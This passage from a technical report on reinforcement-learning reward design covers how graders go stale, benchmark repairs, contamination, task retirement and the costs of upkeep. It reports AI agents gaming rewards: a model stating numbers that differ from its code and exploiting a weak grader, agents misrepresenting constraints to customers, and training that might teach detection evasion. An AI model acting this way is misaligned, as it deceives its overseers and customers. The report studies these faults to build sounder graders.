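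Some of the remaining cheating was hard to detect. In several attempts that looked like grading mistakes, Fable 5.2 described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited a weak grader on an ordinary Terminal-Bench task. Scenarios built to tempt a model may therefore poorly predict how it will behave on a normal training task with a faulty reward.

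## When the task changes under the reward

A reward can become wrong even if nobody edits the grader and the agent never tries to exploit it. A grader depends on facts about the software, the rules, the request and the agent, and any of these can change after testing ends.

| What changes | Example | Validity that fails | Usual error | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software | A website redesigns the page that the grader inspects | Outcome validity, or task validity if the task is now impossible | False negatives | The reference solution stops passing |
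| The rules | A shop shortens its refund period | Outcome validity | False negatives and false positives together | Someone solves the task again from the current rules |
| The request | A later step adds to an earlier one or revises it | Outcome validity | False positives if the grader drops the old tests, false negatives if it keeps outdated ones | Old and new tests run on a reference solution for each step |
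| The agent | The agent has memorised the fix | Task validity | Passes that do not show the ability | Altered versions of the task |

A change in the software can also make a task impossible. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. One task relied on speedtest.net's option to export results as a CSV file, which the site removed. A grader is right to fail every attempt at such a task, but those failures don't measure the agent's ability.

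An agent that has memorised a fix submits a correct patch, so the grader is right to pass it. The problem is with the task, which the agent can now solve without debugging. If the agent instead solves a task every time because it has become better at debugging, the task is still valid but no longer provides a training signal.

### A shop shortens its refund period

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. In one task a customer asks for a refund on day 20, and the stored end state is a database that contains the refund. The shop then cuts the refund period to 14 days and updates the policy the agent reads, but nobody updates the task.

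An agent that follows the new policy refuses the refund, leaves the database unchanged and scores 0, while one that breaks the policy scores 1. If six of eight attempts refuse and two give the refund, the two violations get an advantage of +0.75 and the six correct refusals get −0.25. Training therefore moves the agent towards the old rule, and perhaps towards ignoring the written policy in general. If all eight attempts refuse, they all score 0 and the agent doesn't change, so the harm starts only when an attempt wrongly gives the refund.

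On this task the grader passes every wrong attempt and fails every right one. Youden's index J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is −1, the lowest possible value. Measuring J over all tasks can hide this, because the new rule changes the answer only for customers who ask between day 15 and day 30. If they make up 15% of the tasks, the grader is perfect on the rest, and the agent succeeds equally often on both groups, J is 0.7 overall. Random errors at that rate would only slow training, but these errors all favor the old rule, so an agent can get full marks on every task by applying the 30-day rule regardless of the current policy.

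The usual tests before training would miss the fault. The reference solution gives the refund too, so it still passes, and the untouched database still fails. A builder who records which tasks depend on which clause of the policy can find the affected tasks as soon as that clause changes and have someone solve them again. A sudden fall in the pass rate for customers between day 15 and day 30 would also be a sign of the fault.

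Correcting the stored answer makes an unchanged database the right result, so an agent that does nothing would pass a check of the database alone. The new grader also has to check that the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it refused.

### Stored and computed answers

The alternative to a stored answer is a grader that works out the answer from the current rule. It takes the delivery date, the request date and the length of the refund period, and expects a refund if

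request date − delivery date ≤ refund period.

When the shop changes the period, the builder changes one number and every task follows. But a mistake in the calculation now affects every task it applies to. If the programmer writes "<" instead of "≤", the grader fails the correct refund for every customer who asks on day 14:

| Days since delivery | Correct under the 14-day rule | Stored answer (30-day rule) | Computed answer | Computed with "<" |
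|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| 14 | Refund | Refund | Refund | No refund (wrong) |
| 20 | No refund | Refund (wrong) | No refund | No refund |
| 45 | No refund | No refund | No refund | No refund |

An agent can learn the "<" error because it is consistent, unlike the scattered typing errors in separately written answers. Other errors come from where the grader gets the rule. If it reads the period from a settings file while the agent reads an older policy document, the agent loses reward for following its instructions. If the agent can write to the settings file, it can change the rule to suit its answer. And if the grader calls the shop's own eligibility function, any wrong result from a bug in that function counts as correct. A few hand-checked cases on either side of the limit would catch most of these mistakes, so a grader that computes its answers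 still needs some stored ones.

Some graders fall between the two. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), most banking tasks in τ²-bench get their expected database by replaying a stored list of required actions. If the bank's software starts adding a fee to each transfer, the replay adds the fee to the expected database too. But if the rules change to forbid a transfer on the list, the list is as out of date as a stored database would be.

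Tasks with relative dates need a computed answer from the start. One OSWorld task asks for cars available at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", so the grader has to calculate the month. Epoch AI found that the grader also requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which the instruction never mentions. Calculating the date keeps the task current but doesn't fix requirements that someone added by mistake.

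### Frozen and live environments

Builders can prevent many changes by freezing the environment, which means keeping the software, data and clock fixed. They have to freeze everything the task uses. Terminal-Bench 2.0 stored each task's software in a fixed image, but its tasks could still access the internet. Terminal-Bench (2026) identified nine tasks out of 89 where something outside the image had later changed.

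A live environment uses the real website or service. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data, according to Epoch AI. In one of them, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. The grader looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign would make the task unsolvable. XLANG Lab reports failures in which sites showed agents a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out programs), blocked their network addresses or changed their search forms.

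Live sites cause a further problem in group-relative training, which assumes that all attempts in a group face the same task. Suppose an agent always succeeds when it gets through, but four of its eight attempts meet a CAPTCHA. The four that get through receive an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5. This difference is mostly noise, but if the site blocks agents that click too quickly, training could unintentionally teach the agent to avoid detection.

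A frozen copy keeps scores comparable but becomes outdated as the original changes. An agent may become expert in a version of a shop that went out of use a year ago, and its reward would not fall to reveal the problem. Copies may also be faulty from the start. A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that many cloned websites are too buggy to be useful for training.

For most training, it is better to freeze the environment, a copy of the real software, during a run and replace it deliberately between runs. Running the reference solution on the real software at regular intervals would show when the copy is out of date. Rule changes can also be part of the task. If each group of attempts gets its own refund period, from 7 to 60 days, and the grader computes the answer from that period, the agent can score well consistently only by reading the policy. Live tests are still necessary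 before release, because a copy contains only the kinds of change its builder thought of.

### Corrected re-releases

The maintainers of four well-known agent benchmarks have published corrected versions, which fix both original faults and faults that appeared as the software aged.

| Re-release | What was wrong | What the maintainers did |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (July 2025) | Changed or blocked websites, expired dates, vague instructions, strict graders | Addressed about 300 reported problems, mostly by changing graders |
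| τ³-bench (March 2026) | Wrong expected actions, ambiguous instructions | Made more than 75 task fixes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (May 2026) | Changed dependencies, too little time or memory, instructions that did not match the tests | Fixed 28 of 89 tasks |
| WebArena Verified | Substring matching, vague instructions, misaligned graders | Audited all 812 tasks and rewrote the grading |

XLANG Lab preferred to change OSWorld's graders rather than its instructions, to keep new scores as close as possible to old ones. Many graders that had inspected a page's structure now check its URL, which changes less often. When a task had several reasonable results, the lab added them to the accepted answers. It also marked tasks that depend on changeable sites and replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones.

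The WebArena revision, by contrast, changes what the agent must submit. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains that the agent now returns a structured reply stating whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page. The new grader fails an agent that reaches the right page but never retrieves the requested data, which the original grader passed. It also converts values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" matches "January". *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives, measured on a single agent.

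Dates can make a task impossible even in a frozen environment. Some of the τ-bench airline tasks that Princeton HAL removed refer to past dates, so the agent cannot take the action the customer wants. In its announcement *τ³-Bench* (2026), Sierra, which developed the benchmark, says that many of the τ³-bench repairs came from users, including several from Anthropic.

Repairs make old and new scores hard to compare. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld's maintainers changed about 10% more of the instructions after the 2025 re-release, and that correcting impossible tasks makes models appear to improve. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) measured such an effect on Terminal-Bench. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points between versions 2.0 and 2.1, but their ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.958).

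A stable ranking is less reassuring for training than for a leaderboard, because training compares one agent's attempts at the same task. A task that every agent fails doesn't change the ranking, but it wastes all the computation spent on it. On the repaired tasks, Buchanan and colleagues found that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts under version 2.0 were spent on work that version 2.1 shows to be solvable.

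### When later requests revise earlier ones

Users who ask for a program often ask for changes to it later. Multi-step SWE, the benchmark of long coding tasks by Zeng and colleagues, grades agents on such changes. Each step starts from the agent's existing code, and most graders test both the new requirements and the behaviour that earlier steps established. An agent that breaks an old feature while adding a new one therefore usually gets 0 for the step. The new requirements also come with tests that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that changes nothing gets 0 too.

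When a task changes, some of its old tests have to be revised or dropped. One task has the agent write an interpreter for the programming language Lua and upgrade it from version 5.1 to 5.5. In Lua 5.2, dividing 10 by 2 prints "5", but version 5.3 introduced separate integers and prints "5.0". Keeping the 5.2 test would fail a correct upgrade, but a grader without any of the earlier tests would pass an upgrade that broke the rest of the language. Zeng and colleagues revise an expected result only where the published specification or release changes it. For tasks that move an old application to newer software, the grader replays recordings of the original application's behaviour, adjusted for the changes described in the task's instruction.

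Upgrades of this kind were the hardest of the benchmark's four task families. The nine models completed 2.9% of attempts at them, compared with 15.0% for tasks that only require making code faster without changing its outputs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing requirements, because most upgrade tasks also begin with building a whole system from scratch.

When each step has its own reward, re-testing earlier work can make that reward misleading. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Part of that gap arises because an old bug can make a step fail even if the new work is good. In that case, a reward of zero is a false negative for the new work. A designer could record the new and inherited tests separately to show whether the agent did the latest job badly or never repaired an earlier one. Zeng and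 colleagues suggest a related comparison for future work, in which each step starts from the reference solution for the steps before it.

### When the agent has seen the answer

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public code, which AI companies also use as training data. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a test for contamination, which is whether models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5, which had access to the original fix, questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

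GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the instruction for some tasks. Gemini produced both the description and the changed line of code from a task's identifier. The examples OpenAI published prove that contamination exists, but OpenAI gave no overall rate, so it is unclear how much contamination raised scores.

A model's memory of its training data helps most when a test is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the instruction doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably fail, so training on a reward from these tests would favour recall over debugging.

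OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same search for contamination had found fewer and milder cases in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, starting before the recommendation. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing those tasks.

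The 80.3% score is hard to reconcile with that audit, whose two reviews found 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6% or 65.9%, so at least about 8 or 14 points of the 80.3% came from tasks with a serious fault, depending on the review. Some of these passes could come from weak tests that accept incomplete work, good guesses about unstated requirements, or memorized solutions. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributed, or how much of the 57-point rise was real improvement.

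OpenAI recommends limiting contamination by protecting published tasks with a password and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training data. Neither measure helps once a model has seen the answers. Zeng and colleagues therefore alter public tests before using them. For example, they change account balances and processing limits in tasks based on the Ethereum blockchain, so the expected outputs are new. Altering private training tasks would also be useful, since an agent that meets the same task many times may memorize its answer.

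### Retiring tasks

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would drop a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time. Such a task still provides a training signal, which is lost only in groups where every attempt gets the same score. With eight attempts per group, that happens in 6% of groups at a pass rate of 70%, 66% at 95% and 92% at 99%. The reason to drop the task this early is that the computation may do more good on a harder one. Interviewees also saw a use for some tasks that the agent never solves at first, provided that a person has solved them, because they become learnable later.

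Benchmarks retire tasks much later, because they need results to differ between models, not between attempts. Terminal-Bench counts a task as saturated when every current model in the families it tests solves it five times out of five. Version 4.0 removed two saturated tasks, two whose solutions had become public, and four that models refused or that had unresolved faults. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes the result as a maintenance release with 66 tasks, none of them new.

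Whole benchmarks can also become too easy. The top score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, is 90.2%, up from about 61% when the corrected version came out. Epoch AI's review estimated that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, so there may be little left to measure. XLANG Lab has since released a separate benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

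Retiring tasks once their pass rate is high leaves broken tasks in the pool. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks reject all correct work. Their pass rates stay near zero, so the rule never removes them. Once the agent has mastered 60% of the 900 sound tasks and those have been retired, 360 sound and 100 broken tasks remain, and the broken share has grown from 10% to 22%. The refund task would be one of the broken ones, and its low pass rate would make it look like a hard problem. The pool therefore needs a fresh audit as it shrinks.

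A high pass rate can also come from an exploit, so it is worth reading some passing attempts before dropping a task. Regularly testing the agent on a sample of retired tasks would show whether it later loses the skills they require.

### Choosing a grader for each task

When the mix of tasks changes, another option is to let a model pick or write the grader. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, built a system that does this during training. It starts with one general reward model, a model trained to score replies, and adds to its collection as new kinds of question arrive:

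1. A language model reads the question, the reply and a reference answer, and decides whether an existing grader suits them.
2. If none does, it either looks for a specialised reward model on the Hugging Face website or writes a grading program in Python.
3. A check compares a downloaded model's description with its documentation, or analyses and runs a new program.
4. Graders that pass the check join the collection.

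Feng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5 as the judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Graders chosen by people for each kind of task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

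More than a third of Qwen3's gain came from one set of school mathematics problems, where its score went from 32.0% to 93.7%. Scores on that set depended heavily on answer format, and three fixed reward models drove the score to zero because the agent learned to write answers in the form that a different mathematics benchmark required. RLAR's advantage over the GPT-5 judge is small.

RLAR adapts to new kinds of question, but a changed rule is a different problem. Given the refund task and its old reference answer, it could select a suitable database comparison and still reward the wrong result. It checks that a program runs, but a careful builder would also test whether the program rejects bad work. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on developers' descriptions of their own models. They tested it only on text tasks, with no agents acting in an environment.

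Changing graders during training can make scores for the same task impossible to compare. The selection step uses the reply as well as the question to choose a grader, so two attempts at one task could in principle go to different graders. The average score for that group of attempts would then mean little. Developers should use the same grader for the whole group and change it only between updates, much as the Qwen Team extended its monitor between stages of training.

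### Re-grading and rerunning old attempts

After a repair, the developer has to decide what to do with attempts that already exist. Terminal-Bench builds the answer into its version numbers, which have three parts:

- The first number goes up when the agent's situation changes, for example through a new instruction, different tools or a longer time limit. The attempts have to run again.
- The second goes up when only the grader changes, for example to accept a correct solution it had rejected. The old attempts can stay, but they need new scores.
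- The third goes up for changes such as better documentation or a more reliable reference solution. The old scores still stand.

In the refund example, the decision depends on which policy the agent had read. If it had read the 14-day policy and only the stored answer was out of date, a corrected grader can score its old attempts. If it made those attempts before the policy changed, it was right to follow the 30-day rule. Scoring them by the new rule would penalise it for obeying its instructions, so it has to try again with the new policy.

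Re-grading also requires a record of whatever the new grader examines. A saved copy of the final database is enough to re-grade a refund, but checking whether the agent explained its refusal requires the transcript. ServiceNow saves the agent's reply and a log of the traffic between the agent's browser and the website, so the grader can score an old attempt without the site running. Each result also includes the task's revision number and checksums, which are short codes that change whenever the grading code or the task data changes, so anyone can check whether two scores come from the same version.

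New scores do not undo past training. If the agent learned from the outdated refund tasks, the developer can go back to a copy of the model saved before the rule changed, or continue training with the corrected grader. Continuing works only if the agent still refuses some of the time. If it gives the refund in all eight attempts, they all score 0 and the corrected reward has no effect.

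## What it costs to build a reward and keep it valid

Companies that buy and sell training tasks have disclosed some prices for new tasks, but almost nothing about the cost of repairing old ones. Several interviewees told Barber and Denain, for a study published in early 2026, that a task costs between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but that is rare.

The environment may cost extra. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a simple copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Hundreds of tasks can share such a copy, and if 300 do, it adds about $1,000 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights multiply prices by four or five.

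Interviewees named quality control as the main bottleneck. One founder said finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried about contractors who let a language model do the job.

Estimates of spending vary widely. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending on environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in the following year. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (May 2026), Nathan Lambert repeats hearsay that some American labs pay more than $10 million for a single environment. The newest figure comes from EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), which reports that the six largest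 Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms but doesn't separate environments from other data.

Environments written by language models are far cheaper. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports producing environments with grading code for 1,118 app tasks for a total of $302.12, or about $0.27 per task. The cost was $0.59 in *ToolHazard* (2026) and about $1 in *EnvScaler* (2026). *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that built 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks from 100 scenario names. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used that system and reports $4.10 per environment and $0.18 per task. Checking is expensive here too. Quality inspection was the main cost in *ToolHazard*, and a 100-round testing loop used many of the tokens in *EnvScaler*.

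### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should pay much more for each task. They work at Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering environments to labs, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their calculation has four premises:

1. An attempt will soon use 500,000 tokens (pieces of text). They put the average for leading tasks at 100,000 in August 2025 and assumed fivefold growth in a year.
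2. A million tokens cost $15, the price customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4.
3. The agent makes 64 attempts at each task in a training run, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1.
4. The lab uses the task in five runs.

One attempt then costs $7.50, and each task costs $480 for one run or $2,400 for five. Erdil and colleagues add that data and compute are complements, meaning each is worth less without enough of the other. Spending $2,400 to train on a $100 task would therefore waste most of the money. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

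The total depends heavily on the premises. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change | One attempt | One run | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 1 million tokens per attempt | $15 | $960 | $4,800 |
| $5 per million tokens | $2.50 | $160 | $800 |
| 16 attempts per run | $7.50 | $120 | $600 |
| One run before the task goes out of date | $7.50 | $480 | $480 |

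The token price is the most disputed premise. Erdil and colleagues use the retail price because a lab could sell the same computing time to customers. That is reasonable if customers would buy all of that time, but a lab with spare capacity gives up less revenue. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) suggests a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 per task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. He argues that retail prices can easily be three times what companies pay for compute, and that many tasks need far fewer tokens. He also expects labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the compute to train in them, because they can expand their computing faster than their supply of good tasks.

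Other objections imply higher costs. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that an attempt at a task near the limit of current abilities would need more than a million output tokens, which would double the Mechanize figure. A reader on Redwood Research's blog thought Greenblatt's range was ten or a hundred times too low, since 100 updates with 100 attempts each make 10,000 attempts. But a training run normally spreads those attempts over many tasks, so 10,000 is closer to the number of attempts in a whole run than the number for one task.

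Even if the $2,400 figure is right, it doesn't mean a task should cost about that much. Suppose 30% of $100 tasks are broken, compared with 5% of $1,000 tasks. Buying a $1,000 task instead of a $100 one costs $900 more but saves only $600 in wasted compute on average (25% of $2,400). The expensive task is worth the price only if the agent also learns more from it.

He et al. trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code with different mixtures of real and generated tasks. Results were best at about one generated task per real one. At 3.4 per real one, success was 5% lower than with real tasks alone. This suggests that very cheap tasks can be useful, but only in limited numbers. The experiments also give some support to spending on tasks, because new tasks and environments improved results faster than more attempts at the old ones.

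The prediction remains unresolved. Barber and Denain's price range per task was mostly below "a few thousand dollars" in early 2026, and there appears to be no later published figure.

### The effort of reviewing tasks

Audits of coding benchmarks give some idea of how much work it takes to find faults. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three reviews of each, for a total of 5,097 reviews. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 539, so each task it kept took between nine and ten reviews to find.

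OpenAI did not publish the reviewers' hours or pay. If a review takes half an hour at $100 an hour (both figures are illustrative), the reviews cost about $255,000, or $473 per acceptable task. One reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably removed some sound ones.

Many faults remained after three reviews. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the finished tasks with at least six engineers on each, which added at least 828 reviews.

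OpenAI's engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks five times, for a total of 1,430 reviews. At $50 per review, that is $71,500, or about $287 for each of the 249 tasks they judged broken. Reviewing all 731 tasks this way would have taken 3,655 reviews and cost about $183,000. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* separately audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, while OpenAI estimated that about 30% are broken. The definitions differ, since a task with weak tests is broken but solvable. The commenter reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply, so the faults stayed in place even after the audit had found them.

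### A yearly cost model

No lab, supplier or benchmark maintainer appears to have published what it spends each year to keep rewards valid. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as a one-time purchase that labs reuse for later models. *GUI-GENESIS* likewise treats generation as a one-time cost. Neither includes the cost of checking and updating the copy when the original changes.

A simple model can show what such figures would need to include. Let N be the number of tasks and s the share that go stale in a year. Checking one task costs c, and the checks miss a share m of the stale ones. Repairing a task costs r, and training on one with an undetected fault costs w. The yearly cost is then

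N × [c + s(1 − m)r + smw].

The three terms are the cost of checking every task, repairing the faults found, and training on the faults missed. The inputs below are illustrative. The stale share is close to Terminal-Bench's nine tasks out of 89 affected by outside changes, and w is the Mechanize figure. For 1,000 tasks, checking costs $50,000, repairs $24,000 and missed faults $48,000, for a total of $122,000. The table shows how that total changes if one input is halved or doubled:

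| Input | Illustrative value | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share going stale (s) | 10% | $86,000 | $194,000 |
| Cost of checking a task (c) | $50 | $97,000 | $172,000 |
| Cost of training on a missed fault (w) | $2,400 | $98,000 | $170,000 |
| Share of faults missed (m) | 20% | $101,000 | $164,000 |
| Cost of a repair (r) | $300 | $110,000 | $146,000 |

The share of tasks that go stale matters most in this comparison, which is a reason to use frozen environments and tasks that don't depend on live websites. But the cost of a missed fault is by far the hardest input to estimate. A broken task that fails every attempt wastes only compute, while one that rewards forbidden refunds may mean the lab has to restore an earlier copy of the model and repeat part of the training. At $50,000 per missed fault, the yearly total would be about $1.07 million, almost all of it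 from the 20 stale tasks that the checks missed.

The same input decides whether checking every task is worthwhile. With no checks, all 100 stale tasks stay in training and cost $240,000, about twice as much as the policy of checking and repairing. Checking pays for itself when

w > r + c / [s(1 − m)],

which is $925 with these inputs. If a missed fault wastes only $480 of compute, it would be cheaper to leave the faults in. A lab that considers only compute could therefore decide against checks that would have prevented much more expensive damage to the agent's behaviour.

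The model leaves out faults that were present from the start, sound tasks that reviewers wrongly discard, and faults in code that many tasks share. Shared code deserves separate treatment because a $5,000 review of a grader used by 1,000 tasks adds only $5 per task.

### What automation changes

Generating a new environment for a few dollars can be cheaper than paying someone $300 to repair an old one, but the replacement also needs checking. *GUI-GENESIS* reports that 82.65% of its environments passed the system's own checks, but it also kept those that failed, to match the tasks used in a comparison with real apps. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports an average of about 4,000 tokens per candidate task, which covers building the environments but not completing the tasks or deciding which to accept. In a sample of 100 accepted tasks, every reference solution got full marks, and on the subsets tested,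 leaving out a required operation prevented full marks. These tests give some assurance that the rewards detect incomplete work, but not that they detect unwanted extra actions.

Running a grading program is usually a small part of the cost. He and colleagues measured 41 seconds of grading per coding attempt, compared with 0.4 seconds for mathematics and short coding problems. For the 320 attempts in the Mechanize calculation, that is 3.6 hours per task. Even if one H100 chip sat idle the whole time, it would cost about $9 at their rate of $2.50 an hour. Failed runs add more to the cost. He and colleagues lost 19% of coding attempts to them, and replacing those attempts would raise the $2,400 to about $2,960.

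Model judges cost more because they have to read the attempt. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, reading 500,000 tokens per attempt costs $0.50, or $160 for 320 attempts. A panel of three would cost $480. Cheaper checks may miss important faults, though. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support environment at Uber where agents misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the episodes that an outcome-only reward had scored positively. The paper's remedy relies partly on programs that count records to find unwanted changes and compare claims in the agent's reply with what its tools returned. A designer can pay for a judge only where such programs aren't enough.

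Agents can also reduce the cost of review by screening tasks before people see them. If an agent examines every task at $2 each and sends a fifth of them to a $50 human review, checking costs an average of $12 per task instead of $50. If the agent and reviewers together miss 20% of stale tasks, the yearly total in the model falls from $122,000 to $84,000. If they miss 40%, the total rises to $126,000.

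OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit suggests that such misses are common. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, the agent-based review, which found 200, missed at least 49 of them (20%). The engineers may have been too strict, but "not broken" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task.

Repeating the audit helps only if the repeats make different mistakes. Two auditors that each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same ones. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when the auditor and the agent come from the same model. If both misunderstand a requirement, the agent will write a wrong solution and the auditor will approve the test that passes it. An auditor from the same model may find the deliberate exploits the agent would try, but training gives the agent many more chances to find one. No published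 work appears to measure how often an auditing model misses faults that an agent later learns to exploit.

Auditors from different model families may reduce the overlap, and tests with known near-misses don't depend on an auditor's opinion. People should also review a random sample of the tasks that the agent approved. Reviewing 100 of them once, at $50 each, would cost $5,000. If the reviewers could reliably spot faults and found none, the lab could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the approved tasks were broken.
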